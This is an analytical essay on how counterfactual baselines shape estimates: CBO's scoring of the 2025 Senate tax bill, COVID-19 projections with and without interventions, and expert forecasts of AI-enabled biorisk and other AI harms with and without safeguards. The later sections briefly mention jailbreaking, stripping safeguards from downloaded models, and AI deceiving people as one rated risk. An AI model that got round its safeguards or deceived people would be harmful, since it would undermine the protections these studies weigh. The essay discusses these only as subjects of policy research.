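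The same treatment would give a third estimate of the Senate bill. If there was a 50% chance that Congress would otherwise have extended all the 2017 cuts, the baseline would include half of the $3.8 trillion, and the bill would add $1.4 trillion to deficits (3.3 − 1.9). The bill reduces expected deficits only if that chance was above about 87%. This is a simplification, since Congress could have extended only some of the cuts or extended them for only a few years. Even so, senators who believed the bill saved money were in effect very confident that Congress would have extended the cuts without it.

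### What publishing both estimates achieved

Senators had both numbers before they voted. Merkley had Swagel's letter printed in the Congressional Record, and Crapo cited the saving of about $507 billion in reply. Neither disputed CBO's arithmetic. Crapo objected that the current-law estimate treats keeping people's taxes where they are as a cause of deficits, and Merkley called the other baseline "phony". Anyone following the debate could see that the two sides disagreed about what to compare the bill with, and could calculate how much the choice of baseline changed the estimate.

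CBO's two tables didn't have equal standing, however. The title of the 28 June table describes its baseline as the one for enforcing the budget in the Senate, and the current-law table had no such role. Publishing the current-law table strengthened opponents' argument but didn't lead to a vote they could win. If a body wants paired estimates to settle anything, it has to decide beforehand which one its rules will use, ideally before anyone knows which bill will benefit.

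CBO went back to current law in its later reports. In *Legislation Enacted in the First Session of the 119th Congress* (March 2026), CBO estimated that the laws Congress passed in 2025 would together add $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034. The two baselines are now largely the same for the 2017 tax cuts, because the cuts no longer have an expiry date. If a future Congress repeals them, the repeal will count as a tax increase even against a current-law baseline.

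### The precedent in 2026

In 2026 Republicans used reconciliation again, this time for spending. They advanced four years of funding for the Department of Homeland Security, as AP's *House Republicans’ $95 billion Iran war package clears first hurdle* (2026) reports, and in July the House Budget Committee approved a plan for a further package, including about $60 billion for the Iran war. Senate Republicans put off their own plan until the fall, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026). New spending of this kind adds to deficits against either baseline, so these packages gave the Budget Committee's chairman much less reason to switch baselines. A better test will come when Congress next wants to extend a large temporary tax cut.

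Graham died in July 2026, and Ron Johnson was set to succeed him as chairman, according to Townhall's *Reconciliation 3.0 Is Set to Keep Chugging Forward* (2026). The 2025 budget resolution specifically allowed Graham to adjust the baseline, but the presiding officer's ruling relied on section 312, which is permanent law. A future chairman from either party could cite the same ruling to adjust the baseline.

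On the spending side, House Republican Glenn Grothman asked CBO whether it would publish two projections, one that continues emergency spending and a stricter one that lets it expire. CBO answered in January 2026 that it would if a committee asked, and that it already prepares similar alternatives. The difference can be large. In 2022 CBO followed its usual rules and projected that the money in a new infrastructure law would continue, which added $839 billion to the baseline over 2022–2032.

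## Epidemic projections with and without interventions

CBO could build both of its tax baselines from existing laws, but a baseline for an epidemic also depends on how frightened people would behave if their government did nothing, which nobody knows in advance. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) had to guess at this behaviour in *Report 9*, which projected COVID-19 deaths with and without government measures. Their team at Imperial College London published the report on 16 March 2020, shortly before Britain's first lockdown.

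### Deaths under three strategies

Ferguson and colleagues simulated individual people who could infect each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average and that 0.9% of infected people would die. If nobody did anything about the virus, 81% of the population would catch it. Applying the 81% and 0.9% rates to the roughly 65 million people in Great Britain gives about 470,000 deaths, close to the 510,000 in the full simulation.

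They compared this "unmitigated" epidemic with the epidemic under two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it. In the most effective version, people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine, and people over 70 cut their contacts for a few months. Suppression aims to reduce the number of people each infected person infects to below one on average, which requires distancing by the whole population and possibly closing schools. The government would lift the strictest measures when intensive-care cases fell and bring them back when cases rose.

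| Strategy | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Most effective mitigation | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression, over two years | 8,700–98,000 | No total |

The suppression range depends on which measures the government combines and how early it acts. If each infected person at first infects 2.0 to 2.6 others, the range widens to 5,600 to 120,000 deaths, while the unmitigated figure varies from 410,000 to 550,000. These ranges don't come close to overlapping, unlike UNEP's ranges for emissions with and without climate policy. The fatality rate was much less certain, with a credible interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the unmitigated figure in proportion gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. But a different fatality rate would move the other totals in the same direction, so the comparison between strategies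 is more reliable than any single total.

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumes the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". This is more extreme than a no-policy baseline, because people who hear that hospitals are full will see fewer friends even if the government doesn't tell them to. Ferguson and colleagues considered such changes highly likely. Suppose that voluntary caution alone would have cut deaths to 350,000, and suppression cuts them to 50,000. Policy then avoids 300,000 deaths, but using 510,000 as the baseline would credit it with avoiding 460,000.

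There is some evidence that caution can matter this much. *The Effect of Risk Perception on the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic Influenza Dynamics* found that classical models could hardly reproduce Italy's 2009 flu epidemic, which grew slowly and then abruptly sped up, but a model in which people were cautious at first and then relaxed could. Caution is therefore a plausible explanation, though others might fit the same curve. But the 510,000 figure leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, and Ferguson and colleagues expected demand for intensive-care beds to peak at over 30 times the supply. So it isn't obvious that the figure was too high, even as a no-policy baseline.

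### How the projection came to look like a failed forecast

According to White's *How models change the world*, the British government reversed course and imposed restrictions within days of the report, so the unmitigated scenario no longer applied. Ferguson and colleagues had projected 510,000 deaths in that scenario and far fewer if the country suppressed the virus, so a much lower death toll can't show that their unmitigated figure was wrong.

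Critics have nonetheless tended to treat the figure as a forecast. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, a 2020 critique, calls the report's results for alternative policies "forecasts" and faults epidemic modellers for "incredible certitude". Ferguson and colleagues had encouraged readers to see the figure as a forecast by writing that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths. The complaint about certitude is also partly fair, because they gave the total without a range reflecting uncertainty in the fatality rate.

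*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* (2021) made a more damaging mistake. It kept the condition of no suppression but claimed that the report projected 510,000 British and 2.2 million American deaths "by mid-April". Those totals cover the whole epidemic, and the report projected that daily deaths would peak after about three months. Mid-April is roughly when it projected that intensive-care beds would run out.

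Wrongly dating the projected deaths to mid-April makes the projection look testable. Ferguson and colleagues expected measures to take two to three weeks to affect hospital admissions, so restrictions that began in late March could have prevented few deaths by mid-April. If the report had forecast half a million British deaths by then, it would have been badly wrong, and the lockdown could not have explained the error.

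### Forecasts that prevent their own fulfilment

A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that stop it coming true. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that Report 9 may have influenced the pandemic it modelled, for example through scientific advice to governments. *Performative paternalism* (2025) points out that the public may also respond to a worsening epidemic by following distancing rules more closely than modellers expected. In that case, even a projection that assumes the right policy can turn out too high.

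Suppose a town will have 1,000 deaths if nobody reacts to an epidemic, and each death in a published forecast leads people to take enough care to prevent 0.6 deaths. If modellers publish F, the town has

1,000 − 0.6 × F

deaths. Publishing 1,000 leads to 400 deaths, so the modellers appear to have been wrong by a factor of 2.5. The only forecast that comes true is 625, because 1,000 − 0.6 × 625 = 625. Modellers who want a good record for accuracy would publish 625, and 225 more people would die than if they had published the 1,000.

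The example also shows why modellers might be tempted to exaggerate. If they published 1,500 and the town believed them, only 100 people would die. In her 2021 LSE post, White argues that judgements about which effects are desirable should not influence a model's design, though people might partly evaluate the model by its effects afterwards. That seems right, since a town that discovered the exaggeration would probably ignore the next warning. The modellers can avoid the problem by publishing the 1,000 with its condition and the 625 as their forecast, as long as readers don't confuse the two.

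When governments intervene in an epidemic, the number of deaths that would have occurred without intervention has to come from a model. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes a study of 11 European countries that compared observed deaths up to 4 May 2020 with the deaths its model predicted without interventions. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts the modelled figure at 3.2 million and the deaths prevented by the measures at about 3.1 million, including 470,000 in the UK. Observed deaths were only about 0.1 million, so the estimate of deaths prevented depends almost entirely on the modelled baseline. If that baseline left out people's voluntary precautions, as Report 9's did, the study overestimated how many deaths the government measures prevented.

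### Several teams projecting the same scenarios

Report 9 relied on a single model. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project the same scenarios. Organisers and public health officials usually choose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and set two levels for each, which gives four scenarios (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*). For example, *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years* (Borchering, Mullany and colleagues, 2022) covers scenarios with and without childhood vaccination, each with and without a new variant.

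Each team runs its own model and submits a probability distribution for weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths in every scenario. The hub averages the teams' probabilities, and in most rounds it first drops the highest and lowest. If two teams put the chance of more than 50,000 hospitalisations at 10% and 50%, their average is 30%. This keeps the teams' disagreement in the combined projection, so its range is wider than if the hub averaged their best guesses.

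*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports the hub's 18th round, from 2024, in which nine teams projected six scenarios, instead of the usual four, for the year from April 2024. The scenarios combined three possible vaccine recommendations with two rates of "immune escape", the loss of protection as the virus changes. In the worst scenario, with immune escape of 50% a year and no vaccine recommendation, the projected totals were 931,000 hospitalisations and 62,000 deaths. In the best, with 20% escape and a recommendation for everyone eligible, they were 550,000 and 42,000.

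| Recommendation, compared with none | Reduction with 20% escape | Reduction with 50% escape |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups only | 11% of hospitalisations, 13% of deaths | 8% of hospitalisations, 10% of deaths |
| Everyone eligible | 15% of hospitalisations, 16% of deaths | 11% of hospitalisations, 13% of deaths |

The United States already recommended the vaccine to everyone eligible, so the "no recommendation" baseline removes an existing policy. With 50% escape and the universal recommendation, the projection was 814,000 hospitalisations (95% interval 400,000 to 1.2 million). This interval largely overlaps with the one for no recommendation, 500,000 to 1.3 million. But Loo and colleagues' estimate of the hospitalisations the universal recommendation would prevent, 104,000, has a much narrower 95% interval of 55,000 to 153,000.

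Teams may disagree about how bad the year will be and still roughly agree on how much vaccination would help, because each team runs all its scenarios with one model. However, the narrow interval mostly reflects agreement between models. All the teams assumed that the vaccine would be 75% effective against hospitalisation at release and that uptake would match the previous year's, and the interval doesn't cover the possibility that those assumptions were wrong.

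### Separating wrong scenarios from wrong models

Howerton and colleagues evaluated 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. A projection can miss because the scenario didn't happen or because the model was bad, so they checked the scenarios first. They had data to test 19 of the 28 uncertain factors, and for 14 of those the actual value fell between the two levels the hub had assumed.

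New variants were the biggest problem for the scenarios. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub withheld another round because Omicron had made it obsolete. The 22-week average is the basis for the finding that scenarios stayed close to reality for that long. That finding is generous, because the median was 16 weeks and vaccine uptake was sometimes outside the hub's range well before a new variant arrived.

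Howerton and colleagues could not check the early scenarios' assumptions about distancing and similar measures because they found no sufficiently detailed data on how well people complied. Their evaluation is therefore weakest on the assumptions most similar to those in Report 9.

The evaluation excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. From the remaining weeks, it kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened. It then compared the hub's combined projection with the individual models and with simple alternatives, using the 31% of the original scenario-week combinations that were left.

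- **Individual models:** A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The combined projection's interval contained weekly deaths 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the median individual model. Its overall score was among the best three in 39 of 42 comparisons.
- **No change:** A benchmark that assumed cases, hospitalisations and deaths would stay at their current levels did much worse. The combined projection's error score was 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for hospitalisations and 58% lower for deaths.
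- **Four-week forecasts:** Forecasts that another group had made four weeks ahead did better, and the hub's error score for deaths was about twice as high.

Each side had an unfair advantage in the last comparison. The short-range forecasters usually had much newer data, but they had to submit a single forecast, whereas Howerton and colleagues picked the hub's most realistic scenarios after the event.

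Combining models helped, but the combined projection was still overconfident. It also identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospitalisations or deaths were rising, when hospitals most need a warning. Its worst results came during the Delta wave in 2021, even though the scenarios had covered Delta's true transmissibility. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people may have become less cautious after a quiet early summer. The hub's warning that Delta would cause a resurgence was still useful.

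The best results came during the first Omicron wave, when early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios. But *Agent-based modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in Florida* reports that the hub's shared assumptions made one team's projections worse. The team had to make Omicron less transmissible and more severe than in its earlier work, and its projected wave then grew too slowly. Shared assumptions make models easier to compare, but a poor result may then reflect those assumptions rather than the team's own judgement.

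### Estimating errors in scenarios that never happened

Two of the people behind that evaluation have since criticised its method. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, argue that even the closest scenario usually differs from reality by enough to distort the result. They split the gap between a projection and what happened into two parts:

projection − observed = (projection − what the scenario would have produced) + (what the scenario would have produced − observed)

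A projection can be wrong because of the model or because of the scenario, and the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospitalisations if 30% of people get vaccinated. In fact 40% do, and there are 1,000 hospitalisations, so the projection looks perfect. But if 30% coverage would really have led to 1,200, the model was 200 too low and the scenario was 200 too pessimistic. In the 2023 evaluation, the most realistic scenarios gave the best projections in only 57% of cases, a sign that errors sometimes cancelled out in this way.

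Howerton and Lessler propose two better methods that both use differences between US states. One is to rerun each model with each state's actual vaccination rate, measure its errors, and estimate how those errors change with vaccination. The other is to use the states' results to estimate how many hospitalisations there would have been at 30% coverage, then compare the projection with that estimate.

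Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods on 50 simulated locations, where they knew what would have happened in every scenario. The closest-scenario method gave systematically biased results. Rerunning the models recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10. They still prefer estimating the missing outcomes in most cases, partly because modellers who rerun an old model already know what happened and may be tempted to improve it. Both methods would probably do worse on real epidemics, since the simulation had perfect data and models that were nearly right.

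These methods suit vaccination rates, which vary between states and are easy to measure. They would be much less useful for Report 9's unmitigated epidemic, because researchers would have to extrapolate to a country where nobody changed their behaviour. Forecasts that depend on an AI policy nobody adopts pose a similar problem.

A weaker test checks a model only against the policy that governments did follow. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes one such test on the autumn 2020 wave, in which the model was given the actual sequence of policies but not later hospital admissions. The model reproduced the main turning points, including the downturn around the second national lockdown, but its four-week-ahead forecasts tended to overstate the fall in admissions. A model with that bias may also exaggerate what a lockdown achieves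 compared with doing less. Even a model that passed would not be safe to trust on other policies, because, as Howerton and Lessler show, models that are equally accurate under the actual policy can differ greatly in their accuracy under alternatives.

### How later projections turned out

The hub's 18th round missed the timing of the epidemic. The teams expected hospitalisations to peak between December 2024 and January 2025, but Loo and colleagues report a notable wave that peaked in mid-to-late August and a smaller one in January. In *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025) report a similar miss the year before. Their projections captured the combined winter peak of the three diseases but not COVID-19's several waves.

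Loo and colleagues claim "robust accuracy" for the scenarios with a universal recommendation, the policy in force that year. Projected deaths were close to actual deaths, according to KVIA's *Recommending Covid-19 vaccines for everyone in the US could save thousands more*. The comparison for hospitalisations is incomplete because too few hospitals reported data between May and November. The virus also escaped immunity faster than usual in the summer and more slowly in the winter, so projected deaths may have been close partly because errors cancelled out.

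The match also provides little evidence about the projected benefit of vaccination, because the "no recommendation" scenario never happened. The projections probably overstated that benefit. The teams assumed that the new vaccine would arrive on 1 September, after the summer wave had peaked and too late to prevent many of the year's hospitalisations. A projection can therefore get total deaths about right and still overstate a policy's effect.

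In its 19th round, the hub varied the start date of the vaccination campaign as well as who was eligible. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026) describes eight teams' projections for April 2025 to April 2026, which compare a mid-August start with an earlier one.

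## Expert estimates of AI harm with and without safeguards

The teams in the COVID-19 hub could run the same model with and without a vaccine recommendation. Nobody has a tested model of catastrophic harm from AI, so researchers ask experts to estimate the harm with and without safeguards. A 2025 study covered a single kind of disaster and a short list of measures. A 2026 study covered 24 risks and described the safeguards in one sentence.

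### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters invited for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first overall and then under 13 assumptions about what large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, would be able to do. For two of the assumptions, they also estimated the risk with safeguards.

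| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | Roughly one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

In the influenza case, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the measures remove 0.85 of them, or about 90%. This reduction is the difference between two conditional forecasts, so it may not equal the reduction the measures would cause.

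The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI becomes a great help to amateurs by 2028 and some chance that governments adopt safeguards. It is therefore not the risk without AI. The 1.25% assumes something about AI but apparently nothing about safeguards, so it too seems to include some chance that they are adopted. Suppose an expert puts the influenza risk at 1.25% without assuming anything about safeguards and at 0.4% with the measures, and thinks the measures are 30% likely. She must put the risk without them at about 1.6%, since 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.6% is roughly 1.25%. For her, the measures lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points, not by the 0.85 points between 1.25% and 0.4%.

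These four numbers leave out another useful one, the risk if governments and companies adopt the measures but AI doesn't gain the new ability. Screening DNA orders would presumably also stop some people who never use AI. If the measures lowered the risk to 0.15% in that case, AI would still add 0.25 percentage points with the measures in place (0.4% minus 0.15%), but a reader who compared 0.4% with 0.3% would think it added only 0.1.

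### What the 0.4% assumes

In a memo with the same title as the paper, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the measures most fully. They have three parts:

- Governments require frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to be proprietary with closed weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.
- The models have safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving help its developer has tried to block.
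- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers, and to screen orders for suspicious requests.

The same memo's list of key findings leaves out closed weights. It attributes the 0.4% to AI companies' anti-jailbreaking measures and a legal requirement to screen customers and orders. Williams and colleagues' abstract mentions only "LLM safeguards and mandatory nucleic acid screening". Someone who read only these shorter versions could conclude that the 0.4% requires only better filters from AI companies and a DNA screening law. The experts were also assuming, in effect, a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models, which is a far more contentious policy. The ban is probably important here because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

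Even the full description can be read in more than one way. The memo doesn't list the major economies or specify how well the jailbreaking safeguards work. An expert who assumed that the safeguards nearly always work would estimate a lower risk than one who assumed that a determined user could get around them in a week. It is also unclear how the assumption that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza applies once safeguards stop them from getting that help. The sensible reading is that AI could enable them if it were freely available, but some experts may have read it differently.

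The institute reports that applying the measures for AI models and those for DNA companies together brought the risk close to the baseline. The 0.4% therefore reflects their combined effect, so a legislator can't use it to estimate what DNA screening would achieve if frontier models stayed open.

### How the baseline aged

The median participant expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey and before the paper came out in July.

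The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8%. The virologists were tested individually, but the forecasting question was about the best of five teams, so Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, to compare AI with teams. They found that o3 matched the best team. They think AI has probably also met another of their conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

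AI passing the test early undermines the 0.3% risk estimate as well as the forecast of when AI would pass. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes the test in time. To be consistent, she can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI has passed, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%. By this reasoning, the 0.3% baseline was already out of date when it was published.

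Later forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, well below 1.5%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes this follow-up, which the institute began after August 2025 with 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

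This suggests that the 1.5% was a poor guide to what forecasters would believe once AI passed the test, although the panels were different, so it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Perhaps the experts in the original study imagined that an AI able to pass would also have many other skills that matter to an attacker, and o3 seemed less alarming than that. Some forecasters in the follow-up may also not have known about the result.

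### Novices in the laboratory

The follow-up survey centered on an experiment that tested practical skill directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with all the materials they needed and very little instruction. Their three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus called AAV. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

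In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about the same size, these percentages correspond to four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it.

The internet-only group gave researchers a counterfactual baseline they could observe, which is rare in this subject. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely. For four successes out of 77, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, well below what most forecasters had predicted.

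| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated novices the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

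Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The revision is modest, given that their median forecast for the AI group had been five times too high, but it is defensible. The question covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and many of the people who could cause either are not novices. The trial also tested models that were already ageing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models could correct that more easily than they could make up for a beginner's lack of manual skill.

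The change in the median is also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after forecasters saw the trial result and each other's estimates. Parry and colleagues correctly take this as a sign of growing consensus, but forecasters can agree on an estimate that is wrong.

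Forecasters also estimated the risk if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded at the core tasks. Their median estimate was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts in the 2025 study gave if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The tasks differ, but the similar estimates are some evidence that the earlier figure wasn't peculiar to one panel.

AI met one of the two dangerous conditions in the 2025 study years early, while the other still looked remote in mid-2025. Experts had assigned almost the same risk to both, but the trial suggests that a troubleshooting test was a weak proxy for helping amateurs in a laboratory. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% does not give the benefit of safeguards today, because the 1.5% is the risk under the condition that AI has met, while the 0.4% is the risk with safeguards under the influenza condition.

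### Whether US screening is now an existing measure

On 5 November 2026 the US government published a national policy on screening synthetic DNA. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending around October 2027.

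Screening was previously voluntary. Jason Gammack, who works for a synthetic DNA company, wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies already followed a common protocol, but companies that skipped it could win the orders others turned away. The new policy is therefore a real change, though much narrower than the measure in the 2025 study.

| | Package in the 2025 study | US policy |
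|---|---|---|
| Countries | Major economies | United States |
| Who must comply | DNA and RNA companies | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers |
| Orders | "Suspicious requests" | Sequences of 50 base pairs or more |
| AI models | Closed weights, jailbreaking safeguards | Not covered |

The US government has adopted the policy, so it belongs in any existing-measures baseline with a cut-off after 5 November, even though it isn't yet fully in force. The legal requirement that experts were asked to imagine is still an additional measure. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would bring the United States closer to that requirement by making gene synthesis companies screen all orders and customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.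 What about everyone else?* also says it is up to Congress to cover people without federal grants.

This gap matters because an attacker without a federal grant can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom Wang quotes, hopes the policy will lead companies to screen every customer anyway. He also warns that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt and that people can alter DNA without ordering it.

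The requirement for "major economies" also depends on other governments. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that US rules on who may sell to American customers could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

The meaning of "screening" is also changing. Most companies compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles them. On 13 October, a federal standard was due to switch from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance had not appeared as of 2 October. Experts who made estimates in 2025 were estimating the effects of different policies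 if some imagined the older kind of screening and others the newer kind.

A forecaster updating the 2025 figures would need to lower the 1.25% estimate slightly and attribute a smaller reduction to the remaining measures. If the US policy delivers a fifth of the package's benefit, that estimate falls to 1.08%, and the rest of the package would reduce it by 0.68 percentage points. But the one-fifth share is a guess, and the forecaster can't derive a better one from the 0.4% estimate. The institute would have to go back to its experts and ask about the policy that the government adopted.

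### Twenty-four risks under two short descriptions

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts judged the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

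For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Each expert did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

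| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm, through misuse or accident, from AI abilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. In the business-as-usual scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five were above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

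The fall from 18 risks to five makes the change in the probabilities look larger than it was, because the count changes only when a risk crosses 10%. A drop from 10.5% to 9.5% would remove a risk from the count, while dangerous capabilities fell by more than nine percentage points and is still included. Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a reference level for comparison and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%.

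The percentages are also much higher than those in the biorisk study, and little of the gap is due to safeguards. A yearly risk of 1.25% becomes about 6% over five years if it stays constant, and 0.4% becomes 2%. "Weapons and cyberattacks" also includes far more than epidemics, and $100 billion in losses counts as a "catastrophe". Estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above $10 billion. An expert who added up cybercrime losses over five years would reach the threshold at an average of $20 billion a year.

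The studies also use different averages, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and the Forecasting Research Institute reporting medians. If five experts give 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 66%, their mean is 20% and their median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the study's medians could well be much lower than its means. They also concede that their panel may be unusually worried, since people partly selected themselves and rated their own specialities. They call their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a margin as large as the difference between a 20% risk and a 2% risk.

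### What the experts may have had in mind

Saeri and colleagues admit that different experts "may have imagined different policy packages", which adds noise to the comparison between scenarios. They deliberately kept the description brief because a more specific version, such as a percentage of GDP spent on mitigation, could have anchored experts on a number that even the experts would not know how to interpret in practice.

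Saeri and colleagues are right about GDP, since few people could judge how much less likely a cyberattack would be if the world spent 0.1% of its income on AI safety. But a description can be specific without a budget figure, as the biorisk study's list of measures was. The number of risks is a better defence of the short wording. DNA screening does nothing about unemployment, for example, so the survey might have needed 24 lists of measures, and it already asked for two sets of severity ratings and many other judgements.

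Some of the resulting noise is misleading. Suppose two experts agree that weak rules would cut a 20% risk to 16% and strong rules would cut it to 8%, but one takes "pragmatic" to mean the weak rules and the other the strong ones. Their average is 12%, and they appear to disagree about whether policy works when they differ only on what "pragmatic" means. Experts can also give the same number while imagining different policies. One might expect a licensing law alone to cut the risk to 12%, while another might think that would also take a power to shut systems down. A minister who sees that both wrote 12% still doesn't know which law to pass. The later rounds may have helped a little, since experts could read each other's reasons, but they could also have brought the estimates closer while the experts still had different policies in mind.

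Averaging over many experts can cancel out this kind of noise, but not a bias they share. The scenario calls the efforts "cost-effective", so an expert who takes it literally has to assume that the efforts achieve something. Lower estimates for all 24 risks would therefore be expected.

The largest proportional fall in the table, for "competitive dynamics", may have a similar cause. If companies and governments are all making sensible efforts to address AI risks, they are presumably already racing less recklessly, so the scenario itself assumes part of the reduction in this risk. The same applies to governance failure, another of the 24 risks.

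Saeri and colleagues suggest that the biggest risks may have fallen furthest because experts consider them easier to reduce, because mitigation is already under way, or because a high number has more room to fall. Their survey can't separate these explanations. The last is probably not a full explanation, because power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics but fell less. However, the intervals are wide, and different experts rated the two risks.

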